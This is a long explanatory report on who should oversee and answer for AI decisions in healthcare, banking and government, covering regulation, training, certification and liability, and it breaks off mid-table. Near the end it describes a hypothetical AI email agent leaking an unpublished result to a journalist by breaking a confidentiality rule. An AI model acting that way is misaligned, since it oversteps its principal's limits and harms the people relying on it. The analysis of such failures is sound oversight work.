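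More software may now depend on that review. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the FDA's January revisions allow more products to go on sale without prior FDA review. Under the current guidance, the FDA also won't enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A single recommendation gives the clinician less to compare than a ranked list would.

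### Effective challenge in US banks

A loan officer with a credit score is in much the same position as a doctor with a risk score. Bank regulators deal with this by asking for a second group of experts to test the first group's work.

In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced the main US guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The new guidance covers complex statistical and financial models, including many kinds of AI, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

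Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. They need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank for others to act on what they find. A hospital's AI team might have the expertise but lack the standing if managers could ignore its advice to switch off a tool.

To validate a model, these experts examine whether its design and assumptions make sense, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. They normally finish validating a model before anyone uses it. If the bank needs the model sooner, the Federal Reserve advises it to pay closer attention to the model's limits, tell the people affected about them, and consider restricting the model's use.

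Banks should also validate models they buy, even when the vendor keeps the code or data secret. They can ask how the vendor designed and tested the model, and compare its outputs with real results. Hospitals that buy AI tools face the same problem and could do the same.

Banks have an advantage over many other users of AI because they find out whether borrowers repay, but they learn this only about the people they lent to. If a model wrongly rejects good applicants, the bank never sees them repay, so the error may not show up in its results.

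A loan officer still has to think about a model's output after the model has been validated. The agencies want people who use the output to understand the model's limits and supplement it with other information. Managers can also question a model's methods when its results surprise them.

The guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which can take actions by itself.

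In November 2026 one of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), issued a framework for bank examiners that covers those systems. The OCC now calls them "Super Intelligence", a term it took from an October executive order. Under the framework, controls should depend on how much harm a system could do, not on how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments might need tighter control than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. The most consequential uses may need more independent validation. But Newsroom America reports that the framework is a resource for examiners, not a new set of expectations for banks.

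### Clinical safety officers in the NHS

NHS rules divide the work between the company that makes a system and the organisation that uses it. One standard covers manufacturers of health IT and the other covers hospitals, GP practices and other care providers, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Manufacturers and care providers both employ clinical safety officers, who hold a professional registration and look for ways a system could harm patients.

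The manufacturer uses a clinical safety case report to argue that its product is safe. It must make the report available to the organisation receiving the product, according to the standard, as quoted by Safehand (2025), a clinical safety blog. Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, the manufacturer also submits a hazard log, which lists possible harms and what the manufacturer has done about them. If the supplier passes the full assessment, NHS England's Clinical Safety Group issues a Clinical Authority to Release. The documents must also be good enough for the hospital to make its own informed risk assessment.

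For example, the manufacturer of a head-scan tool might record the hazard that a doctor will take "clear" as proof that there is no bleed. Only the hospital would know that a junior doctor reads scans alone at night, which makes that mistake more likely. It could arrange for a senior colleague to look at those scans before the patient goes home. Dividing the duties this way lets the assessment use what both the manufacturer and the hospital know.

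A clinical safety officer does not have to be an AI specialist. The officer may be good at imagining how a doctor could misuse the tool, but still needs somebody else to measure how often it misses a bleed. So a radiologist can trust that both organisations have thought about hazards, but learns little from this about how accurate the tool is on the hospital's own patients.

The standards are also due for replacement. The current versions date from 2018, and NHS England accepts that they don't adequately address AI's risks. In 2025 it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and other experts. Participants wanted the standards to remain mandatory, but said that they lacked rules on governing AI, that systems needed stronger monitoring after going live, and that current ways of making organisations comply were insufficient.

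For now, health bodies are only required to "have regard to" the standards. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 will allow future versions to bind both health bodies and IT suppliers. A public consultation on revising the standards ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England.

### Average performance and the individual case

The main objection to relying on approval is that approval is based on average performance, while a professional has to decide about one person. Suppose specialists test a head-scan tool on 1,000 patients with bleeds and it finds 950 of them. Fifty of the patients have had brain surgery, and the tool finds only 30 of those. The specialists can truthfully report that the tool detects 95% of bleeds, but when a radiologist uses it on patients who have had brain surgery, it detects only 60%.

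Specialists can report results for each group separately, but only if they think of the group and have enough patients in it. If the test had included only five patients with earlier surgery, the tool would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing at most one of them, a result that would have given nobody much reason to worry.

Supporters reply that checking continues after approval. Bank validators compare a model's outputs with real results for as long as the bank uses it, and a hospital can do something similar. Continued checking is worthwhile because some approved systems have failed in local use, and systems that start well can get worse. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine learning models degraded over time in 91% of cases, as new data drifted away from the data they were trained on.

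Monitoring is a good answer to the objection that approval goes out of date, but it takes time to work. If a hospital saw 176 bleeds, as in the Stockholm study, about nine might be in patients with earlier brain surgery. The tool in the example would miss three or four of those, and about five among everyone else. Someone would notice the pattern only by finding the misses and sorting them by surgical history, and by then three or four patients might already have been harmed.

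In intelligence work, specialists may never learn the right answer. Some participants in the CETaS study asked how a system could gain credibility if it was suited to one very specific situation and had no track record.

Medicine may soon have to rely more on monitoring. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, whose outputs can vary and change. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, the agency proposes to test a device's competence on benchmarks and then confirm it in clinical use. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Doctors would then have less reason to trust some devices than they have to trust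 a potassium test, because specialists would still be finding out how well the devices work while doctors were using them.

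## The view that professionals need training or a certificate before they can question AI

If specialists are still finding out how well a device works, the doctors who use it need some way to question its results. People who hold the third view doubt that doctors can do this without preparation. In the missed-bleed example, they would ask whether anyone had taught the radiologist which bleeds the tool tends to miss. A radiologist who didn't know would have had no particular reason to doubt the tool's "clear" result.

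People disagree about how much preparation professionals need before they can question AI. Some surgeons want clinicians to hold a certificate for each AI tool they use, while several recent guides for clinicians recommend only training. Others think a professional's ordinary expertise is enough.

### A certificate for each tool

In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for a US surgical society, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) tentatively argue that surgeons should have certified training in each AI tool's known failures, limits and proper uses. Their reason is that surgeons master a new instrument by handling it, but learn less from using an opaque AI system because they often can't see how it reached a recommendation.

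They expect certificates to help patients and courts. A surgeon either holds one or doesn't, which gives an "objective, binary confirmation of competence". If a surgeon used a tool without a certificate and didn't tell the patient, a court could find that the patient never gave informed consent, even if the operation met the usual standard. Surgeons and hospitals would also have a benchmark to cite if someone sued them.

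A certificate could also set a uniform minimum standard of training. Without one, each hospital decides what counts as trained. Hashimoto and colleagues note that many hospitals lack the money and technical staff to build their own oversight. A small hospital could adopt a specialist society's certificate instead of writing its own course.

The hours of training would add up quickly, because each tool would need its own certificate. Mayo Clinic has 17 algorithms in use in its radiology practice. If each certificate took two hours, a radiologist who used all 17 would need 34 hours of courses, and more whenever a developer released a new version.

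Certificates could also give false assurance. Hashimoto and colleagues accept that a clinician who holds one could still use a tool on the wrong patient. In their example, a tool trained on cases of Crohn's disease gives a wrong answer for someone with ulcerative colitis, a similar disease. They want developers to build in barriers against such mistakes, which implies that the certificate won't prevent them all.

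It isn't clear what the examination would test, either. *A Competency Framework for Medical AI Education* (2026) found that medicine still lacked a dedicated framework of AI skills for its professionals. In *Passing is not entrusting*, a paper on intensive care, Nica, Istrate and Povoa (2026) point out that language models now pass medical licensing exams, so a correct answer may be poor evidence of the judgement a doctor needs at the bedside. A written test on AI would have the same weakness, because AI could probably pass it too.

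The most serious objection is that requiring certificates could silence the people who know the case best. A nurse might notice that the patient who fell is becoming confused, and think the "clear" result must be wrong. The nurse could be right despite having no certificate in the head-scan tool. In the UK exercise on AI-assisted intelligence, officials with little technical knowledge dropped out of parts of the discussion even though nobody had asked them for a qualification. A formal requirement would give such people another reason to keep quiet.

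Hashimoto and colleagues propose certificates for clinicians who use a tool, and a hospital could adopt their proposal while letting anyone question an output. It would have good reason to require fewer qualifications for questioning, because a mistaken question usually leads only to a second look at the scan, whereas a person who wrongly trusts the tool may send a patient home with a bleed. Overruling the tool should require more qualifications than questioning it, because rejecting a correct output can also harm the patient.

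### Training without a certificate

Supporters of training think professionals need to know something about AI, but much less than a specialist does. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* proposes a framework for therapists in which the goal is "not AI expertise but functional competence". Under this framework, therapists should be able to evaluate a tool within their own field, spot risks and discuss the tool with patients. The amount of training would depend on how they use AI.

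*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a 2026 review, gives a fuller list of skills. Clinicians should know what a system is for, understand its performance figures and recognise patients unlike those in its training data. They should also notice implausible outputs, record when they rely on the system or override it, and report incidents. The review compares this to the competence a doctor needs to use ultrasound safely, and says institutions should provide the training and technical support.

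The ultrasound comparison is useful because it focuses on how a device's output can be misleading. A doctor learns that gas in the bowel can hide what lies behind it on an ultrasound image, without learning how to build the scanner. Similarly, a radiologist using the head-scan tool would learn where it missed bleeds in Geneva. A general course on neural networks would take longer and wouldn't teach the radiologist where to look.

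What people need to learn also depends on what they have to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight. At the first, a person takes over when the system fails, so a radiologist has to be able to read scans without it. At the second, the person detects the system's errors, which requires knowing what they look like. At the third and most demanding level, the person relies on the system when it is right and intervenes when it is wrong, so that the two together do better than either alone. One course is unlikely to prepare people equally well for all three.

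Training can fail in the same way as a certificate. In a randomised trial of physicians who were all trained in AI literacy, wrong AI advice still lowered their accuracy. This is a reason to test whether a course changes decisions before treating attendance as proof of skill.

### Domain expertise alone

The British GP committees whose motion appeared in Pulse saw full medical training and experience as the basis for challenging an AI. The judges in *Whiting* took a similar approach to citations, since a lawyer can follow their rule by reading the cited case. The reasoning is that an error in an individual case usually conflicts with facts the professional already knows.

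This works when the professional can find the right answer independently. It works less well when the task is to decide how to test a system. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a 12-week study of a university team building a chatbot to give lecturers teaching advice. A researcher joined the team, observed about 71 hours of its work and interviewed developers and teaching consultants.

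The consultants knew what good teaching advice looked like, and the developers needed their help to write criteria for judging the chatbot's answers. But the consultants struggled to write the criteria because they knew little about AI. They also grew tired of repetitive evaluation work and worried about putting their knowledge into training data. This was one small project with three developers, and bad answers in this field rarely injure anyone. Still, it suggests that people who are good at judging an answer may need help designing a test for thousands of answers.

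### What EU law requires

EU law comes closest to the view that professionals need training before they can question AI. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems and splits the duty of human oversight between the developer and the organisation that deploys the system.

The European Commission's official text of *Article 14* requires the developer of a high-risk system to supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias. The overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. The developer can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deploying organisation to carry out.

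The deploying organisation must then assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the necessary support, under Article 26(2) (European Commission, *Article 26*). So a hospital that trained its radiologists but didn't let them override the tool would breach the rule. The article doesn't mention a certificate or define "necessary". *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which includes a compliance checklist, leaves the organisation to decide what level of AI literacy overseers need.

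The Act is stricter about using faces or other physical traits to identify people at a distance. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do great harm.

A broader duty, in Article 4, covers AI systems of every kind. The original version, in force from February 2025, required developers and deploying organisations to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, explained that organisations needed no certificate and didn't have to measure what staff knew. But it warned that just asking staff to read the instructions would often be insufficient. Even a degree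 in AI development was not necessarily enough, because its holder might not know the risks of the particular tool or the legal issues.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that article on 27 July 2026.

| | Old Article 4 | Article 4 since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of developers and deploying organisations | Take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that staff have sufficient AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of staff's AI literacy |
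| Level each person must reach | "Sufficient", without a definition | No guarantee of "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual" |
| Role of the Commission and member states | None in the article | Support organisations' efforts; the Commission publishes practical examples |

Lawmakers gave cost as a main reason for the change, saying that the old duty didn't suit every organisation and was a particular burden on smaller businesses. An earlier text from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, went further and would only have required governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. In *EU AI Act* (2026), the German training platform AI Campus welcomed the decision to keep a duty on organisations, though it provides AI courses and so has an interest in the matter.

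The new wording limits only Article 4. Article 26(2) still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent, but that duty hasn't started. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Annex I includes medical device law, so the later date would apply to a head-scan tool that needs an outside body's assessment before sale, as most diagnostic software does. Until then, the weaker literacy duty is the only one of these three provisions that applies to the hospital.

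A system already on the market when the high-risk duties start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also relax Article 14 where product safety law already gives equal protection. It cannot relax Article 26, so the hospital would still have to find competent people.

Competence will be hard to inspect even then. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of how to enforce oversight duties, points out that an inspector can see that an organisation assigned and trained someone, but that this is a poor guide to whether the person can really overturn an output.

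### How a novice can judge an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed a more general version of this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He asked how a novice who doesn't know enough to settle a question directly could decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He identified five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals by people who can judge expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

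A radiologist is an expert on scans but a novice about the AI tool. Goldman's problem arises when a professional can't check an output directly, as with the ward doctor's risk score, or when the radiologist wonders how far to trust "clear" results in general.

Arguments are the weakest source of evidence when the "expert" is an AI system. Goldman thought a novice who couldn't follow the technical reasoning might still notice that one expert answered every objection and the other didn't. He also warned that a quick, smooth answer may show only polish. A tool that marks a scan "clear" offers no argument. A language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so its fluency is even less informative than a person's.

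Agreement helps only if the experts reach their views at least partly independently. Goldman's example was a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so counting them adds nothing. The same applies to AI tools. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a bleed and a tool misses five. If a second tool has the same miss rate but its errors are unrelated to the first's, it would miss about one in ten of those five. Together the two tools would miss a bleed in about one patient in 2,000. A copy of the first tool would miss all five. Two products trained on similar scans will fall somewhere between these cases, and a radiologist can't tell where from the brand names.

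Credentials carry over better to AI systems, which can receive regulatory clearance or accreditation. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a proposal to license AI systems somewhat as states license doctors, with boards that could suspend the systems. A novice still has to judge whether the issuers of a credential are competent and work out exactly what they examined.

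The developer of an AI system has a product to sell, so someone new to AI can ask who paid for the tests, who chose the patients and whether anyone without a financial interest repeated the work. Professionals ask the same questions about drug trials and need no technical training to do so.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still check whether it happens on the predicted day. AI systems are well suited to this kind of test because a specialist can run a system on thousands of old scans and count its errors, which would be impractical with a human expert. But one radiologist sees too few bleeds to compile such a record alone, and has to trust whoever counted the errors.

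### Talking about a field without practising it

Some people are neither practitioners in a field nor outsiders like Goldman's novice. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) and *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), separate "contributory expertise", the ability to do the work of a field, from "interactional expertise", the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it.

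Collins tested the idea personally after about three decades of studying gravitational-wave physicists. Collins and a physicist in the field answered the same seven questions, and nine other specialists tried to tell which answers were the physicist's. Seven couldn't decide and two chose Collins's, even though Collins couldn't have built a detector or analysed its data.

A radiologist with interactional expertise in AI could tell whether a developer's answer about testing was evasive and explain to the developer why a certain kind of miss matters. But Collins and Evans think people acquire this ability by spending a long time among practitioners, and that reading alone isn't enough, so a short course won't provide it either. A hospital could reasonably aim for one or two such people per department, who might gain the experience by working with its AI team. Their colleagues could then bring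 questions to them.

Collins and Evans also give opponents of certificates one of their best examples. After the Chernobyl disaster contaminated hill farms in northern England, government scientists tested a soil treatment using sheep kept in fenced plots. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would do badly in pens. The scientists went ahead, but later abandoned the experiment for much the reason the farmers had given. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they were contributory experts on sheep and hills. The scientists needed enough interactional expertise to learn from them, and an AI specialist in a hospital may need the same when a nurse objects to an output.

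### Questions a radiologist can ask without AI training

*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, treats scepticism as part of patient safety and lists what they should demand from developers and hospitals. It includes a statement of the tool's intended use, test results for different groups of patients, a plan for monitoring and a process for switching the tool off. A radiologist looking at the patient who fell could turn that into questions such as these:

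- **Does the result fit the other findings?** If the patient takes blood thinners and is getting drowsier, a "clear" result fits badly. The radiologist should read the scan again and may want another one in a few hours.
- **Did anyone test the tool on patients like this one?** Earlier brain surgery, an unusual scanner or a blurred image could each make the published results a poor guide.
- **What would change the answer?** The developer may be able to say whether thinner slices or a more sensitive setting would have produced an alert. With a risk score, the doctor can correct a mistyped blood pressure and see whether the score moves.
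- **What doesn't the tool look for?** A "clear" result from a tool that detects only bleeding is no evidence about a fracture or a stroke.

Anyone can ask these questions, but judging the answers takes some knowledge. The radiologist should realise, for example, that a perfect result on five patients shows very little. Doctors already learn to judge drug trials this way. *From Algorithm to Bedside* recommends teaching future doctors AI literacy alongside medical statistics, which would build on that skill.

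### Questions that need an AI specialist

Other faults don't show up in any single case, however well the professional knows the patient. Data leakage happens when information from the test cases gets into the training data, which makes the test results look better than they should. A developer might train a tool on two scans of a patient and test it on a third. The tool might then do well partly because it was trained on scans of the same patient. To rule this out, a specialist has to trace which patients' scans went into each set.

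Calibration is the match between the risks a system predicts and how often the event happens. If a tool is well calibrated, about eight in every hundred patients with a score of 8% will become seriously ill. A badly calibrated tool may rank patients in the right order but underestimate every patient's risk. Checking calibration requires data on many patients. Among 200 patients with a score of 8%, a well-calibrated tool would predict 16 cases of serious illness, but chance could easily produce anything from about nine to 23.

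Drift is a change in a system's performance over time, often because the patients, the equipment or the way doctors work has changed. Suppose a hospital sees 15 bleeds a month and a new scanner doubles the tool's miss rate from 10% to 20%. The misses would rise from one or two a month to about three, spread among several radiologists. A radiologist who becomes suspicious should report it, but a specialist would have to compare many months of results to tell a real change from chance. The specialist would also need radiologists to confirm which scans showed a bleed.

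A certificate would help radiologists understand the answers to these questions, but it wouldn't let them find the answers on their own. The developer may be the only one who knows which scans it used for training, and only the hospital can pay someone to follow hundreds of patients.

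## The view that organisations and developers should answer, not the nearest person

People who hold the fourth view argue that responsibility should depend on how much control each party has, and that the professional at the end of the chain often has the least. If only the developer knows which scans it used for training, and only the hospital can pay someone to follow hundreds of patients, it seems unfair to blame the radiologist for what the developer or the hospital failed to do.

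### Who controls what

In the missed-bleed example, the developer chose the training scans and which settings to offer. The hospital chose the tool, the setting, the number of scans per shift and how soon a second radiologist would re-read them. The on-call radiologist chose only how to read one scan in the time available, and had no way that night to undo the earlier choices.

Control also matters because a developer can prevent more future errors than one professional can. Suppose 50 hospitals use the tool and each sees 200 patients with bleeds a year. If the tool misses 10% of bleeds, it misses 1,000 a year. A developer that cut the miss rate to 8% would prevent 200 of those misses. A radiologist who sees 20 patients with bleeds a year could correct only about two, even by catching every miss.

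The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, now argues that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm, according to Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that an AMA brief gives physicians, developers and health care organisations separate duties.

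In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA would hold that organisation responsible for the product's harmful errors. This is the AMA's strongest argument, because a doctor who isn't allowed to switch a tool off has even less control than one who chose it. The AMA also describes a system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the physician may have no way to verify.

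The AMA represents the doctors who would otherwise be sued, and the other groups have interests too. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to monitor how the systems perform. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, told a *Newsweek* summit that hospitals and leading AI companies are in a "standoff" over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Even if all these groups agree that responsibility should follow control, each can still say that someone else had control.

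### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person is held responsible for something they had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the human may absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to EPIC, a network for ethnographers, in its description of one of Elish's talks.

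One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Other instruments seemed to show too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission found that the operators' actions had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but it also criticised their training, their written procedures, the design of the control room and organisations' failure to learn from earlier incidents.

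Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as the clearest example. The plane flew into a storm between Brazil and France, and ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. When the readings became inconsistent, the autopilot switched itself off, as its designers intended. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little training to do. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift.

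The cockpit's stall warning then made things worse. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer rejected the reading, and it started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. MIT Technology Review later compared the accident with a crash involving a self-driving Uber.

The pilots and plant operators did make serious mistakes, and Elish's point is not simply that they were scapegoats. The designers had left them to take over at the worst moment with misleading information, and their mistakes were then the easiest part of the story to tell. Two famous accidents can't show how often this happens, but they do give investigators something to look for, such as a person with formal authority over a system but too little time or information to use it.

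A radiologist who misses a bleed because the tool marked the scan "clear" is in a milder version of this position, since the radiologist can see the whole scan, while the operators at Three Mile Island could not see the whole of their reactor.

### Clinicians as liability sinks

Doctors could end up in the same position even if no one plans it. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, compare the clinician to a heat sink, which draws heat away from a computer chip. A "liability sink" draws liability away from everyone else who helped to build, buy and run the AI system. The paper's declaration of interests lists Tom Lawton, a clinician who heads clinical AI at Bradford's hospitals, as "a potential liability sink". The group works mainly at those hospitals and the University of York.

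They trace the problem to the usual way of designing these systems. The software uses a patient's electronic records to recommend, say, starting insulin for diabetes. The clinician, who has talked to the patient, can accept the recommendation or replace it. But the clinician may not know that the system is less accurate for people from some ethnic backgrounds, and the recommendation may make the clinician doubt a sound judgement. Deciding before seeing the recommendation helps only when the clinician's decision matches it. When they differ, the clinician still has to choose between them.

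NHS guidance requires a health professional to take the final decision and warns that the professional may be legally accountable for it. An injured patient usually finds it easier to claim against the doctor and the doctor's employer than to prove a defect in the software. Lawton and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, noting that in many Tesla collisions Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact, which left the driver in charge but unable to do anything.

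Clinicians also often feel responsible for a patient's injury even when the organisation is at fault, and some suffer depression or post-traumatic stress. Many cope by learning from the mistake, but they can't learn much from an AI error that nobody can explain. Lawton and colleagues expect many clinicians to respond by switching the AI system off.

Their argument is about what could happen, and they don't count how many clinicians courts have held liable for AI errors. The General Medical Council has so far opened few investigations into doctors' use of AI, so the risk in Britain is still mostly a prediction.

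Workload could make that prediction come true. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that buys a system said to outperform doctors. The clinic asks its doctors only to review the system's outputs and gives them more patients, because reviewing takes less time. If a doctor with a seven-hour day went from 20 patients to 60, the time for each would fall from 21 minutes to seven. Most doctors would probably accept whatever the system suggested, which is known as automation bias. The clinic would have created the conditions for that bias, but each decision would be recorded under the doctor's name.

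Lawton and colleagues would rather redesign the software than simply move the liability. A system could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests or risk of a heart attack, rather than recommend insulin, and the clinician and patient could discuss the options. A more advanced system could talk to the patient directly. The clinician would still be liable for the decision, but would understand more and have a real choice. The maker would answer for defective information, under product liability rules adapted to AI.

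This would give the clinician a better role but no way to check the predictions. Someone would still have to test them on many patients.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many governments have responded to the risks of AI by requiring a person to oversee it. Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and identified two flaws. The policies rely on people to oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence suggests people often can't do. As a result, the policies make faulty and controversial systems look acceptable without fixing them. The public gets a false sense of security, and the agencies and vendors can avoid accountability because a human officially made the decision.

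Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public then reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process.

Suppose a benefits agency wants software to flag fraudulent claims, with a caseworker confirming each flag. The agency could first test its caseworkers on 200 old claims, 40 of which the software had wrongly flagged, so that nobody would lose benefits during the test. If the caseworkers corrected only ten of the 40, the agency could not present their review as a safeguard. It would have to improve the software, change how caseworkers review the flags or give up the plan.

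Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation to choose competent overseers. Green would also make it show in advance that they catch errors. This would shift the burden of proof onto the organisation. At present, a person who has wrongly lost benefits may have to show that the agency's oversight failed.

The second flaw depends on the first. If caseworkers could reliably catch wrong flags, a rule requiring them to review each flag would protect people. A test in advance could overstate how well they catch errors, because they would know that some of the claims were wrong and would probably look harder than usual. Green wrote about government. A private hospital has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval, though its board could demand the same evidence before buying a tool.

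### The responsibility gap

The arguments so far assume that someone had enough control to answer for the harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias questioned this in *The responsibility gap* (2004). With an ordinary machine, Matthias reasoned, the operator is responsible as long as the machine behaves as its manual describes. If the brakes fail without warning, we stop blaming the operator, who no longer had control. We can then look to the manufacturer. Machines that learn are different, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

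1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee how it will behave.
2. A machine that learns can come to behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted.
3. For some of what such a machine does, therefore, neither of them has the necessary control and foresight.
4. So neither can fairly be held responsible, and no one else is in a better position.

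Matthias concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the gap as a matter of degree: the more complex a technology is and the less people can control it, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible.

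The argument is awkward for the fourth view because it excuses developers as well as doctors. But Matthias, a former programmer, doesn't want to excuse companies. He told The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

### Replies to Matthias

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

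The third step is especially open to doubt. The developer of the head-scan tool can't predict which patient's bleed the tool will miss, but it can predict that the tool will miss about one in ten, and it can decide whether that is good enough to sell. The hospital can decide whether to arrange a second reading. Both foresee the kind of harm and roughly how often it will happen, which is enough for most purposes. A company that sells brakes knowing that one set in a thousand will fail can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which set would fail.

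The second step may not apply to the head-scan tool either, if its developer finalised the software before sale and it doesn't learn from new patients. It applies better to systems that keep changing or that carry out long tasks by themselves.

A different reply separates blame from the duty to explain. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, defend "strict moral answerability". They argue that whoever sets an AI agent to work owes an explanation to the people it affects, even without having done anything wrong. This is because that person or organisation had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. So the first step of Matthias's argument may be true of blame but not of answerability.

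Their main example is a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of emails an hour. She can't approve each message without losing the benefit of the agent, but she can set rules beforehand, specify when the agent must ask her, and later read its logs and improve the rules. Suppose the agent tells a journalist about an unpublished result. Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure that could have caused the leak: specification (she never wrote a rule about confidentiality), translation (the software converted her rule into something narrower), compliance (the agent broke a clear rule) and inspection (she ignored an earlier leak in the logs). Knowing which one happened helps to identify who else should answer, but the research leader owes the first explanation in every case.

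In the missed-bleed example, this would require someone from the hospital to explain to the patient why the hospital chose the tool, which setting it used and why the second reading came days later. The radiologist would explain the reading itself. The example doesn't exactly match the argument by Baum and colleagues, which is mainly about agents that act continuously, because the head-scan tool produces one output that a person can still reject.

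Answerability closes only part of the gap. The patient may want compensation as well as an explanation, and answerability alone doesn't determine who pays. An insurance fund could pay without anyone being at fault, which is one way a gap in blame might be tolerable. Lawton and colleagues mention a proposal for clinicians and software companies to pool their risks through such insurance.

### Varying responsibility with the AI's role

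If control varies from one use of AI to another, responsibility could vary with it. Zhang (2026), in *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, proposes four levels of medical AI, based mainly on how autonomous the system is and how much it affects the doctor-patient relationship. The level would determine who has authority to decide, what the doctor must tell the patient and who is liable if something goes wrong. The AI itself would not be legally responsible at any level.

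Giorgetti and colleagues base their view on the principle that the more a human is involved, the greater the human's share of responsibility. They contrast an X-ray, which records the patient's state for the doctor to interpret, with software that combines the patient's data with medical knowledge and proposes a diagnosis. They regard such software as a decision-maker working alongside the doctor, so they consider it unreasonable for the doctor to carry all the liability.

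The table applies this principle to four ways of using the head-scan tool. The steps are an illustration and not Zhang's own levels.

| How the hospital uses the tool | Who decides that the scan is clear | Who would mainly answer for a missed bleed |
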